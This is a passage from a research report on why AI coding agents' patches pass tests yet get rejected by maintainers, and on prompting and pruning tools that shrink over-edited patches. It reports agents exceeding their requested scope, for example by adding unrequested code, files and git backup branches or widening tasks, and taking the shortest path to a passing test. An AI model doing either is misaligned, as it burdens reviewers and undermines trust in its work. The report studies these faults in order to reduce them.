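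The maintainers also reviewed 47 developer patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree with each other and standards change, so even a good patch can fail a second review. Whitfill and colleagues allow for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests for 60% of tasks, and maintainers would merge them for 24%. The adjusted merge rate is 24%/0.68 = 35%, which narrows the gap with the test pass rate from 36 points to 25.

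Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing patches. The gap stayed about the same when Whitfill and colleagues counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

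The calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. A small check supports this, as maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is much smaller and very uncertain among only the best models of their time.

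#### How many rejections were about excess

Maintainers who turned down a patch chose a main reason:

| Reason | What it covered |
| --- | --- |
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and damages it |
| Code quality | The code is verbose, ignores the project's standards, or similar |

The study charts the results for each model without giving totals in the text. Its discussion makes clear that maintainers rejected patches for both wrong behaviour and poor quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* highlights METR's remark that "a meaningful chunk" of rejections were for basic functional errors. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), read the chart as showing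 that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had many patches that failed only on quality, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on that, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

None of the three rejection reasons covers scope alone. A bloated function and a badly named variable both count as code quality problems, and there is no separate category for a patch that rewrites unrelated code without damaging it. So we don't know how many patches were rejected for over-editing, and can't attribute the whole 24-point gap to it.

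The set-up also hid some of the excess from the maintainers. Whitfill and colleagues removed leftover debugging files from the patches by hand, because nobody had told the agents to delete them, and for the first few patches they told the maintainers to ignore such files. They also asked the maintainers to disregard the project's test requirements. A stray `reproduce_bug.py` or a missing test therefore should not have kept a patch from being merged, though either might have in a real review queue.

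#### METR's caveats

Whitfill and colleagues don't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a pull request after comments, and better prompts might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, reviewed old issues, and may have recognized some of the developer patches. The study covers one harness and part of one benchmark, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Ritter adds that judgments of code quality are partly personal opinion. The maintainers rejected 32% of the developer patches, which suggests that review in general is partly a matter of opinion.

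An earlier METR comparison, *Research Update* (2025), shows that agents' patches can be both too long and incomplete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the resulting patches. None was mergeable as it stood. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four added too few tests, three had faulty or missing documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated very roughly that the patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, and at least 15.

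Most of those complaints were about missing work. But in one task, which asked for a function that cuts up text containing emoji, the agent's version opened with three type checks that the maintainer's version didn't have. It also added a helper function to list every possible cutting point in advance, while the maintainer's code stopped when it reached the right one.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

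Field studies can show what happens when authors can revise a patch and maintainers can ignore it. Three of them draw on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that agents made on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025, so their results overlap. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 2026) compared merged and unmerged pull requests and read a sample of the unmerged ones. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, 2026) also included a sample of pull requests written by people. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026) looked for signs of why humans merged or rejected agents' pull requests.

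In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labeled or renamed as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 up to July 2026, seven of which disappeared before anyone could read them closely.

| Study | Agents' or flagged pull requests read | No reason given | Size given as the reason |
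| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 228, with no real human review | Not counted separately |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 376 | 8 |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 117 | Not counted separately |
| Raskin and colleagues | 1,779 | 439 | 37, including some that were too small |

The last row needs some caution, because Raskin and colleagues also write that most of their pull requests came with no reason, which doesn't match the 439 in their table. Size is a rare explanation whichever is correct.

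Rejection for size was more common for Claude Code than for agents overall. Claude Code accounted for seven of Nakashima and colleagues' eight cases, or about one in eight of its 55 sampled rejections that came with feedback. In one case the contributor apologized for the large pull request, closed it and promised several smaller ones. None of the 41 rejections of human pull requests that came with feedback was for size. At the agents' overall rate, about two would have been expected, so this is only weak evidence that the problem is peculiar to agents.

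Ehsani and colleagues group complaints about oversized patches under unwanted features, a category of 24 that also includes work the project didn't want at all. One reviewer in that category wrote, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller pull requests. Duplicates (142) and failed automatic checks (99) were much more common.

In Ehsani and colleagues' data on 33,596 pull requests, unmerged ones are only somewhat larger than merged ones. A random unmerged pull request changes more lines than a random merged one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If maintainers often closed huge patches without explaining why, the difference would be much larger. Even this modest difference may not come from impatience with long diffs, because larger patches also tend to attempt harder jobs. Failed checks distinguish merged from unmerged pull requests better than size does.

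The kind of change may matter more than its length. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' fixes for slow code more often when the fixes removed code than when they added new mechanisms. This held among fixes by the same agent in the same project. A project's past treatment of agents' pull requests predicted merging even better, which suggests that some maintainers had decided before reading the diff.

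#### What reviewers let through

Unneeded edits do the most lasting damage when a project accepts them. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that 79.1% were merged with no visible request for changes and no corrections by a reviewer. Reviewers intervened in 15.4%, half the time by asking the agent to revise and half by editing the code themselves. Most of these interventions concerned missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks and the project's conventions. The study didn't measure whether the other patches contained surplus code, but any they did contain was merged with them.

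Smaller faults often lead to revision rather than rejection. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 10.6% of review comments on accepted pull requests were about style, compared with 8.9% on rejected ones. Documentation also made up a larger share of the comments on accepted pull requests. Reviewers seem to spend time on details when they already expect to merge the patch.

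Reviewers and maintainers also spend time on patches they end up rejecting. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that even irrelevant fixes received a median of three comments before someone closed them. Rejected fixes typically changed between 81 and 293 lines, depending on the reason for rejection.

### Too many patches and absent authors

Many complaints about AI contributions have little to do with what is inside any one patch. The reasons that Raskin and colleagues collected can be grouped by what the maintainer objected to:

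| Object of the complaint | Reasons and number of pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| Excess or disorder within the patch | Unreasonable size (37); changes that don't fit together or don't match the description (49) |
| The patch as a whole | No value to the project (92); a fault that never occurs, or a feature nobody had discussed (46) |
| Too many patches | Duplicate of an open pull request (76); issue already fixed (18) |
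| The author | Suspicious profile (82); no reply to comments (20) |
| Rules and use of AI | Broke the AI policy (141); looked AI-generated, with no other reason (117); broke other guidelines (88) |

The first row covers at most 86 pull requests, or 5% of those that the researchers read. Some of the second row is related to over-editing, since a patch that only reformats code or guards against an impossible input is itself an unneeded edit. But most of these maintainers can't have meant size when they complained of slop, because the median flagged pull request changed only 37 lines in two files, and only one in twenty changed more than about 1,600 lines.

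The data come from only 76 projects, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied 42% of the pull requests. Other projects may close unwanted work without labeling it. Maintainers can also be wrong about whether AI wrote something, though only 4.1% of the authors protested.

#### How DataFusion changed its rules

Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. With so many patches to test, the automatic tests fell so far behind that on some days jobs waited more than seven hours to start.

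*That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (Saucer, 2026) describes the same flood from another contributor's perspective. On one day in September, three pull requests addressed the same problem, and all three looked like unedited agent output. Saucer could have given the issue to an agent just as easily. The project lacked someone to check whether the agent had solved the right problem, and that work fell to the reviewers.

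DataFusion responded with several changes:

- Contributors without write access may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- The project's AI policy tells agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers more readily close pull requests from prolific authors who ignore comments or answer with raw agent output.
- Tests run in the contributor's own copy of the project, which uses the contributor's computing allowance.

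These rules cover the number of patches and the conduct of their authors, but none limits the size of a patch. Lamb handles excess within a patch through ordinary review and now presses "Request changes" far more often. One pull request contained long explanatory comments. Over several rounds, Lamb asked the author to read the comments and put them in their own words, and the pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another began with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests that made a change in behaviour hard to verify. DataFusion merged a 191-line version that showed the change clearly.

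Both patches improved a great deal, but only because an experienced maintainer pushed for it. The number of open pull requests was still climbing at the start of December. This growth in review work seems to be widespread. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

Policies elsewhere also focus on human involvement and disclosure. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects had AI policies. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

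### Maintainers who welcome agents' patches

Some maintainers welcome AI-assisted patches. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), de Icaza estimates that AI is now involved in about 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, the library he maintains for building terminal programs. Early AI fixes covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year they have mostly been "in the right ballpark". People who once would have filed a bug report now send a patch, and de Icaza values even an imperfect one as proof that a real user ran into a real problem.

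De Icaza's main criticism of the agents is that they tend to take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library, which is nearly the opposite of over-editing. DataFusion has had similar trouble with a series of narrow patches to one part of its query planner. Each patch added a special case for a new kind of query and led to more bugs that produced wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. A rule favouring the smallest diff would have made that problem worse.

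De Icaza copes with the volume by having Claude and ChatGPT review each patch before he reads it line by line. If a contributor disappears after submitting an important fix, he cleans up the patch and merges it anyway. This works for a maintainer who is willing to pay for the models and has time to finish other people's work. The Godot game engine project, which receives far more contributions, has strict rules on AI. The project turned down a small, production-tested fix from de Icaza, who had disclosed using AI to write it.

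Bloomberg has had good results by keeping agents' pull requests small. *Pomona* (2026) describes a tool there that scans a project for minor faults and submits a separate patch for each one. In its first three months with one team, the tool produced 39 pull requests, 26 of them to fix linter violations, and the team merged 32. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created when someone ran the tool again before a colleague had reviewed the first patch. A team member started each repair by hand so that the team could control how many patches arrived.

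## Instructing agents to change less

A reviewer can ask for a smaller patch after reading it, as Lamb did at DataFusion, but asking the agent beforehand would take less work. This works only if models can edit less when asked. In short functions, adding one clause to the prompt removes about a third of the excess editing. There is much less evidence for whole projects.

### One clause added to the prompt

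Zhu and colleagues ran their 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting on the 400 damaged functions, once with each of two prompts. Both prompts contained the same specification, code and standing instructions, which already ruled out changes to the function's parameters and built-in description. One prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

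Excess edit distance fell in all 50 settings, and the average dropped from 0.195 to 0.131. In a 100-token function with a one-token bug, that is roughly a drop from 25 added tokens to 15. Added branching and nesting fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 points to 83.7%, with gains in 40 settings.

The models responded very differently:

| Model | Excess without / with the clause | Repairs that pass, without / with the clause |
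| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 / 0.228 | 71.3% / 78.5% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 0.344 / 0.165 | 77.0% / 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.395 / 0.226 | 72.3% / 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.299 / 0.159 | 82.3% / 83.3% |
| GLM 5, without reasoning | 0.097 / 0.041 | 84.0% / 88.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | 0.070 / 0.056 | 91.8% / 93.2% |
| Qwen3 235B 2507, without reasoning | 0.304 / 0.296 | 71.5% / 73.4% |

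OpenAI's models started with the most excess and reduced it the most in absolute terms. GLM 5 made the largest proportional cut, 57%. Opus 4.7 barely changed because it was already close to the known repair. Qwen3 also barely changed, though it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.5 with the clause still had about twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it, so choosing a different model can matter more than changing the prompt.

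With the clause, the pass rate fell by about four points for Magistral Medium and DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.4 without reasoning made smaller edits, but they added slightly more branching and nesting than before.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4's edits larger by default, but smaller when the prompt contained the clause (an excess of 0.226 with reasoning and 0.285 without). Reasoning may help the model follow its interpretation of the request. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' view that models over-edit because they treat a repair as a request for robust code, but the result comes from only one model.

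Zhu and colleagues also tried stronger wordings on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Repairs that pass | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit worked well here because none of the known repairs touches more than two lines. It would be a bad rule for real projects, where even fixes that take an engineer 15 minutes to an hour average 14 lines. Asking for the smallest patch is also risky because it encourages shortcuts like the one-line `return None` in the date example. The request to locate the bug first had the highest pass rate of the five and still cut the excess by more than half.

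### Minimality instructions in whole-project systems

Results from the 28 leaderboard systems are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues searched the systems' papers, technical reports and code for instructions to keep patches small. Systems with an explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than developers did, those with only implicit guidance changed 50% more, and those with no instruction changed 191% more. Luo and colleagues conclude that wording has little influence on patch size compared with how a system produces its repairs.

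The difference in patch size between systems with explicit instructions and systems with none is statistically significant but small. A random patch from one group is larger than a random patch from the other about 58% of the time. Luo and colleagues don't report which group tended to write the larger patches, but their three pairwise comparisons are most consistent with each other if it was the group with explicit instructions.

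That doesn't show that the instructions made patches longer. Designers may have added them because their agents were already writing long patches. The systems also differ in their models, tools and how often they revise a patch, and any of these differences could hide the effect of a one-sentence instruction. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show that the implicit guidance caused the small patches in its group. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model both prompts.

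The tasks differ as well. Zhu and colleagues' models answered once, from a short prompt that ended with the instruction. An agent on the leaderboard may read thousands of lines of code and test output between the instruction and its last edit. Luo and colleagues also count tests and scratch scripts, which an agent may not treat as part of the fix it was told to keep small.

So an explicit instruction doesn't guarantee short patches, but nobody knows what those systems would have written without it. No published experiment seems to have compared patch sizes from the same agent on the same issues with and without the instruction. The closest is FixedBench, where one sentence allowing agents to make no change made them much more likely to leave working code alone. Wording can therefore have a large effect on agents in whole projects, at least on whether they edit at all.

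### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic offers users a sample instruction for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to add files, abstractions and options that nobody requested. Under this instruction, a bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up, a one-time operation doesn't need a helper function, and the agent shouldn't add comments or type annotations to code it didn't change.

The sample's rule on defensive code is the most useful because it gives the agent a way to decide when a check is needed. The agent should validate input only where it enters the system from users or outside programs. In the date example, the type check is unnecessary if only the project's own functions call `parse_date`, but reasonable if the dates come straight from a web form. The agent still has to find out where the dates come from.

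Anthropic's suggested sentence about cleaning up scratch files already appeared in its older guide for the Claude 4 models. The sentence can conflict with other advice in the current guide, which is that agents on long tasks should keep a list of tests in `tests.json` and a set-up script called `init.sh`. A user who wants the agent to clean up scratch files but keep these two has to tell it which helper files are temporary.

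*Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to one of its newer models, includes a similar sample instruction for high effort settings, at which the model deliberates longer and may tidy or refactor unasked. Lowering the effort is another option for routine work. Fable 5 also occasionally creates unrequested backup branches in git, which a diff doesn't show. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that Opus 5 can widen a task and often saves longer documents than earlier models did. It suggests telling the model to mention a better approach in one sentence and then do the task as asked. Anthropic gives no figures for how much any of these instructions shrinks a patch.

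OpenAI builds similar rules into its own coding tool, Codex CLI. According to a summary on the documentation site Mintlify, the tool's prompt tells the agent to ignore unrelated bugs, keep changes minimal and run the formatter only on files it has changed. Before finishing, the agent should check git's list of changes and remove scratch files and any inline comments it added.

Small differences in such rules can matter. Another Codex prompt, reproduced in *System Prompt of Codex*, requires the agent to commit its changes and leave the working folder "in a clean state". In git, a folder is clean when it has no uncommitted changes, so an agent could comply by committing its scratch script along with the fix.

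OpenAI's *code-review-change-size* (2026), a review instruction from the Codex project, says changes should stay under 800 lines, or 500 if the logic is complex, unless they are mechanical. For larger changes, the reviewing agent explains whether the author can split the patch into stages. The limit would catch the 16,881-line pull request that Tian and colleagues described, but not a one-line fix with 60 lines of validation.

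#### Shorter prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic now recommend fewer instructions. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by 10–15% in OpenAI's internal coding-agent evaluations and cut token use by 41–66%. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. It had read records of its own staff's use and found that the old instructions often contradicted each other. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

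Claude Code's old prompt told the model to write no comments by default. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". This should make patches look more like the rest of the project, but not necessarily make them shorter, since a heavily commented project now gets heavily commented fixes.

Neither company's result shows whether patch size changed, so the results don't prove that rules about scope are unnecessary. They do suggest stating such a rule once and keeping it short; the clause Zhu and colleagues used was ten words long.

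### Instruction files in the repository

Developers who don't want to repeat a rule in every request can put it in a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness gives the agent at the start of each task. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends `AGENTS.md` for lasting guidance, and more than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of model and harness on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had already written a file. The agents attempted each task without a file and with a model-generated one, and they also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file.

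The files did not significantly change the share of tasks the agents resolved. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. But generated files made the agents 20% to 23% more expensive to run, and developers' files added up to 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, developers' files raised the average cost of a new task from $1.15 to $1.30.

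The extra cost came partly from agents following the file's instructions. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the project. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. That contrast exaggerates the effect, since a project whose file doesn't mention uv may not use it. But when Gloaguen and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without a file, they also found that agents with the file used project-specific tools more.

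It isn't clear that agents would follow a rule about scope as well as an instruction to run a named command. Running a command is a simple action, whereas "don't refactor" requires the agent to judge every edit. The Cursor user who got five Markdown files from one request had a rule against them. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with an instruction file also wrote more files, though they didn't measure patch size. An instruction file that demands thorough testing could therefore make patches larger, even if it also asks for small ones.

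Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to minimal requirements, because unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. A one-line rule on scope fits that advice if the project's reviewers enforce it.

A script can enforce some rules even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. Claude Code supports Stop hooks, which are scripts that run when the agent is about to finish and can keep it from stopping. A Stop hook could look for new files in the project's top-level folder and send the agent back to deal with them, but it can't easily tell whether a new defensive check inside a function is needed.

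### Scratch folders and ignore rules

An agent that is supposed to delete its scratch files at the end may fail to do so, or may reach its step limit first. A scratch folder that git ignores removes the need to delete them. The developer adds a folder such as `scratch/` to `.gitignore`, which lists names and patterns for git to leave out, and tells the agent to put its temporary work there. A leftover file such as `scratch/reproduce_bug.py` then stays out of the patch.

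Contributors to someone else's project shouldn't add this rule to `.gitignore` as part of a bug fix, because that would itself be an unrequested edit. They can put it in `.git/info/exclude` instead, a local file that never becomes part of a patch.

The same arrangement works for notes that an agent needs in later sessions. Anthropic advises giving Fable 5 a place, such as a single Markdown file, to record lessons from its work. Keeping that file in an ignored folder lets it stay on the developer's computer without reaching a reviewer. However, the agent may need to know the file's exact location, because some search tools skip ignored files by default.

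Ignore rules have several gaps:

- They match names and locations, so a script that the agent leaves in the top folder still gets into the patch.
- They don't affect files that git already tracks, such as an existing test the agent has modified.
- A broad rule against new `.md` files would stop most summary documents, but it would also silently drop a manual page that belongs with the fix.
- Test runners may ignore git's rules. The Python tool pytest, for instance, can find and run a forgotten `test_bug.py` in the scratch folder.

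No published study seems to have counted leftover files with and without a scratch folder. A scratch folder probably helps little with agents like those Goel and colleagues tested in Copilot CLI, which rarely left scripts behind, and helps more with agents that write many notes and reports.

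## Removing unneeded edits after the patch is written

A tool can also shorten a patch after the agent has finished, by removing an edit and checking whether the fix still works. Choosing the check is difficult because a real bug doesn't come with hidden task tests. The tool has to rely on the tests that the agent and the project already have, or on a model's judgment. With either, it can leave unneeded code in the patch or delete code that somebody wanted.

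### Asking the model to justify each change

In a self-audit, the model reviews its own work. Goel and colleagues showed each model the issue and its own finished diff, then asked it to justify every block of changes and drop any it couldn't justify, without running any code. In the date example, only the fix has a good justification.

Seventeen models audited 6,345 passing patches and removed 1,238 of their 13,729 code units. Goel and colleagues graded the removals with the stricter check described earlier, which uses the developer's patch as well as the task tests. By that standard, 813 of the removed units were unneeded, for a precision of 65.7%. The patches contained about 2,290 unneeded units, so recall was only 35.5%.

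The removals broke 1.8% of the patches, but the audit changed only 1,540 patches. If the 1.8% refers to all the audited patches, about 7% of the changed patches stopped working, and the audit is a little less safe than it looks.

The models could partly distinguish edits the issue called for from those it didn't. Among the units that the task tests didn't need, they removed 40.5% of those that added behaviour missing from the developer's version, but only 14.7% of those that matched it. They removed 2.6% of the units that the tests needed. They still kept most of the unrequested behaviour, perhaps because defensive checks are easy to justify.

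### Reverting each change and rerunning the tests

Test-based pruning replaces the model's judgment with an experiment on each unit. The version that Goel and colleagues tried works as follows:

1. Run the agent's own tests twice on the finished patch, to make sure they pass reliably.
2. Revert one unit of code.
3. Run the agent's tests again, along with the project's existing tests.
4. If everything passes, leave the unit out. Otherwise, restore it.
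5. Go on to the next unit, but never remove the last one left.

If the agent in the date example wrote a test that `parse_date("")` returns `None`, this procedure would leave only the fix.

The procedure worked on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches. In 3,777 of the others, the trajectory contained no test command that could run on its own. Some of those agents had checked the fix with a temporary script and then deleted it. Deleting scratch files can therefore also remove the evidence a pruning tool needs.

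| Method | Patches covered | Code units removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 1,238 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 997 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 863 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Pruning with the project's tests only | 2,495 | 1,220 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 80.0% |
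| Removing only what both the audit and the third method reject | 2,344 | 229 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

With both sets of tests, pruning finds nearly twice as large a share of the unneeded code as the audit does, but more than half of the code it removes was needed. The 89.1% in the last column also makes pruning look safer than it is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches have only one code unit, and the procedure never changes those. The roughly 270 failures are all among the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

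Necessity precision rose from 0.936 to 0.975 on average, but the score doesn't reflect this damage. A patch that has lost half of its fix still scores 1 if removing any remaining part would make the check fail. Removing only the units that both methods reject is much safer, but it barely improves on the audit alone and finds even less of the unneeded code.

#### Stopping at the first passing run

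A harness could also avoid late additions by submitting the patch as soon as all the agent's own tests pass. Goel and colleagues simulated this for 3,031 attempts in which the agent had kept editing after that point. Average necessity precision rose only from 0.700 to 0.710, and 83 patches no longer passed the task tests.

The later edits changed source code in only 208 of 2,939 patches that still passed. In 1,472 they changed only tests, documentation or configuration, and in 1,259 they cancelled each other out. If the agent stopped early, the reviewer would therefore mainly lose some tests and documentation.

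### TRIM: removing whole attempts first

TRIM, the method that Mathai and colleagues developed, also removes changes and reruns tests, but it uses the trajectory to decide which changes to remove together. TRIM replays the trajectory, ignores edits that the agent later undid, and treats everything between two test runs as one attempt. It then works through three stages:

1. Remove all the edits from one attempt at a time.
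2. Group the surviving edits by file, and remove one file's edits at a time.
3. Remove single edits.

TRIM accepts a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. In the thorough version, each stage repeats until it can't remove anything more, because removing one edit sometimes makes another removable.

The Linux memory leak described earlier shows why this order saves time. SWE-agent had changed 21 lines in five blocks over three attempts. TRIM checks each removal with a script that triggers the bug. It removes the first two attempts, one at a time, and the bug stays fixed. The third attempt has to stay. The whole patch is in one file, so the file stage removes nothing. TRIM then removes two of the three edits in the third attempt, leaving the three lines that fix the bug.

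Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM on repairs of 293 kernel bugs, and it shortened the patches by 17.9% to 32.9%, depending on the harness. They also used a language model to judge whether each patch was equivalent to the developer's. The share of bugs with an equivalent, working patch changed by about one percentage point or less, so the shortening doesn't seem to have done much harm.

#### Compared with delta debugging

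Delta debugging, a technique from the late 1990s, is the usual way to reduce something while preserving a chosen property. Applied to a patch, it removes groups of changed blocks and tries smaller groups when a large one is needed. It doesn't use the agent's trajectory, so it must find by trial and error which blocks depend on each other.

Delta debugging shortened patches from CrashFixer, a harness for kernel crashes, by 31.5%, and TRIM shortened them by 32.9%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But TRIM needed about 2,600 test runs, compared with about 5,200 for delta debugging. Each run takes around 30 minutes on the kernel, so TRIM saved roughly 1,300 hours of machine time. The hardest bug took delta debugging 43 runs, or more than 21 hours if they run one after another, while TRIM never needed more than 16 runs, or eight hours, for any bug.

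A faster version of TRIM goes through each stage only once. It used about 2,400 runs and produced the same patch as the thorough version in 96.4% of cases. For a project whose tests finish in seconds, any of these methods would be practical, and the trajectory would matter much less.

#### Compared with asking an agent

Mathai and colleagues also asked an agent to shorten the patches. They used mini-SWE-agent with the model Gemini 3 Flash, which could run the same test as TRIM and had up to six hours and $5.60 per patch. The results depended on what the agent received, and each range below covers patches from the four harnesses:

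| Material given to the agent | Patch length removed | Invalid results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patch | 2.1% to 5.5% | 3.8% to 6.8% |
| The trajectory | 10.5% to 13.4% | 25.5% to 44.9% |
| Both | 2.4% to 6.4% | 11.6% to 17.5% |

The invalid results included cases where the agent had brought the bug back, made the patch longer, or changed the wrong files. Mathai and colleagues counted these as no reduction. TRIM removed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the agent did at its best setting.

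Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested only on CrashFixer's patches, removed 8.9% to 9.9%, slightly less than the best result there from Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model. Neither is a current frontier model, so the comparison may understate what agents can do now.

#### Why TRIM broke fewer Python patches

On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM used the tests the agent had written and run during the repair. Of 330 passing patches by SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, 327 still passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests after trimming, and 18 became identical to the developer's fix.

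TRIM left most of these patches unchanged, so the three failures were among 93 shortened patches. That is a failure rate of about 3%, compared with about a quarter for the patches that the pruning by Goel and colleagues could change. One likely reason is that TRIM had easier material to remove, mostly reproduction scripts and build or configuration files. TRIM also removes whole edits made by the agent, while Goel and colleagues' procedure removes blocks of the final diff, which may be only part of an edit. The tests could also explain the difference, because TRIM used tests from the whole repair and the other procedure used a single test command.

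### RECAP: a model that rewrites the patch

RECAP, the patch-shortening model from Luo and colleagues, can write new code instead of just deleting lines, which is necessary when an agent has used twenty lines for something that takes five. One agent had handled four SSL settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks, and RECAP replaced them with a single loop that did the same thing.

RECAP runs after an existing harness has produced a patch. It receives the issue, the relevant code and the patch, and returns a new patch. It is based on Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues trained it on 5,540 examples from three sources:

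- 1,227 pairs of correct solutions to a programming problem, in which one solution keeps more of the original code than the other.
- 533 commits that mix a fix with other work, each paired with the fix alone.
- 3,780 examples based on developers' patches from SWE-bench's training set. GPT-5.2 padded short patches with needless helpers, special cases and comments, or wrote long patches from scratch, and the developer's patch was the target. In 328 examples the patch was already short, and the right answer was to leave it alone.

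In the first phase of training, the model learned to imitate the short versions and explain how it arrived at them. In the second, it learned to prefer developers' patches to its own attempts. The second phase was essential. The four systems in the test resolved an average of 325 of 500 tasks with their original patches. That average fell to 293 when an untrained Qwen shortened the patches, and to 276 when a model trained only in the first phase did. With the fully trained model, it rose to 332.

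Luo and colleagues explain that the first phase taught the model to cut too much and the second taught it to cut less. That doesn't quite fit their method, because they trained it to avoid attempts longer than the developer's patch. The model may instead have learned to favour correct patches, since the preferred patch in each pair was a developer's working fix.

#### Three ways to use it

RECAP has three modes. The unconditional mode rewrites every patch. In the judge-guided mode, a language model first assesses each patch. RECAP then rewrites patches the model judges wrong, keeps those it judges correct and short, and rewrites those it judges correct but long only if the risk seems low. The test-guided mode rewrites every patch but restores the original if the new version fails the tests.

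| Mode | Average lines changed, relative to developers | Passing patches broken, out of 1,300 | Failing patches repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original patches | +242.14% | n/a | n/a |
| Unconditional | +4.24% | 93 | 121 |
| Judge-guided | +9.76% | 74 | 107 |
| Test-guided | +18.55% | 0 | 115 |

Much of the drop from 242.14% to 4.24% comes from one system, SWE-agent, whose patches started at 690.91% above developers'. The average for the other three still falls a lot, from about 93% above developers' to about 3% below. Prompting doesn't match this result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to shorten the patches using the same material, each system resolved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

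The zero in the last row isn't achievable in ordinary use, because the test-guided mode used SWE-bench's own tests. On a real project it would have to rely on the visible tests, and could then accept a broken patch. The unconditional mode, which uses no tests, broke 7% of the patches that had worked, although it repaired more patches than it broke. A developer who has already confirmed that a fix works would probably not accept that risk for a shorter diff.

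RECAP also appears to remove most of the tests that agents add, including any that a maintainer would want. The developers' patches in this comparison exclude their tests, and RECAP's patches still touch about 2% fewer files.

### RefUntangle: undoing refactoring mixed into a fix

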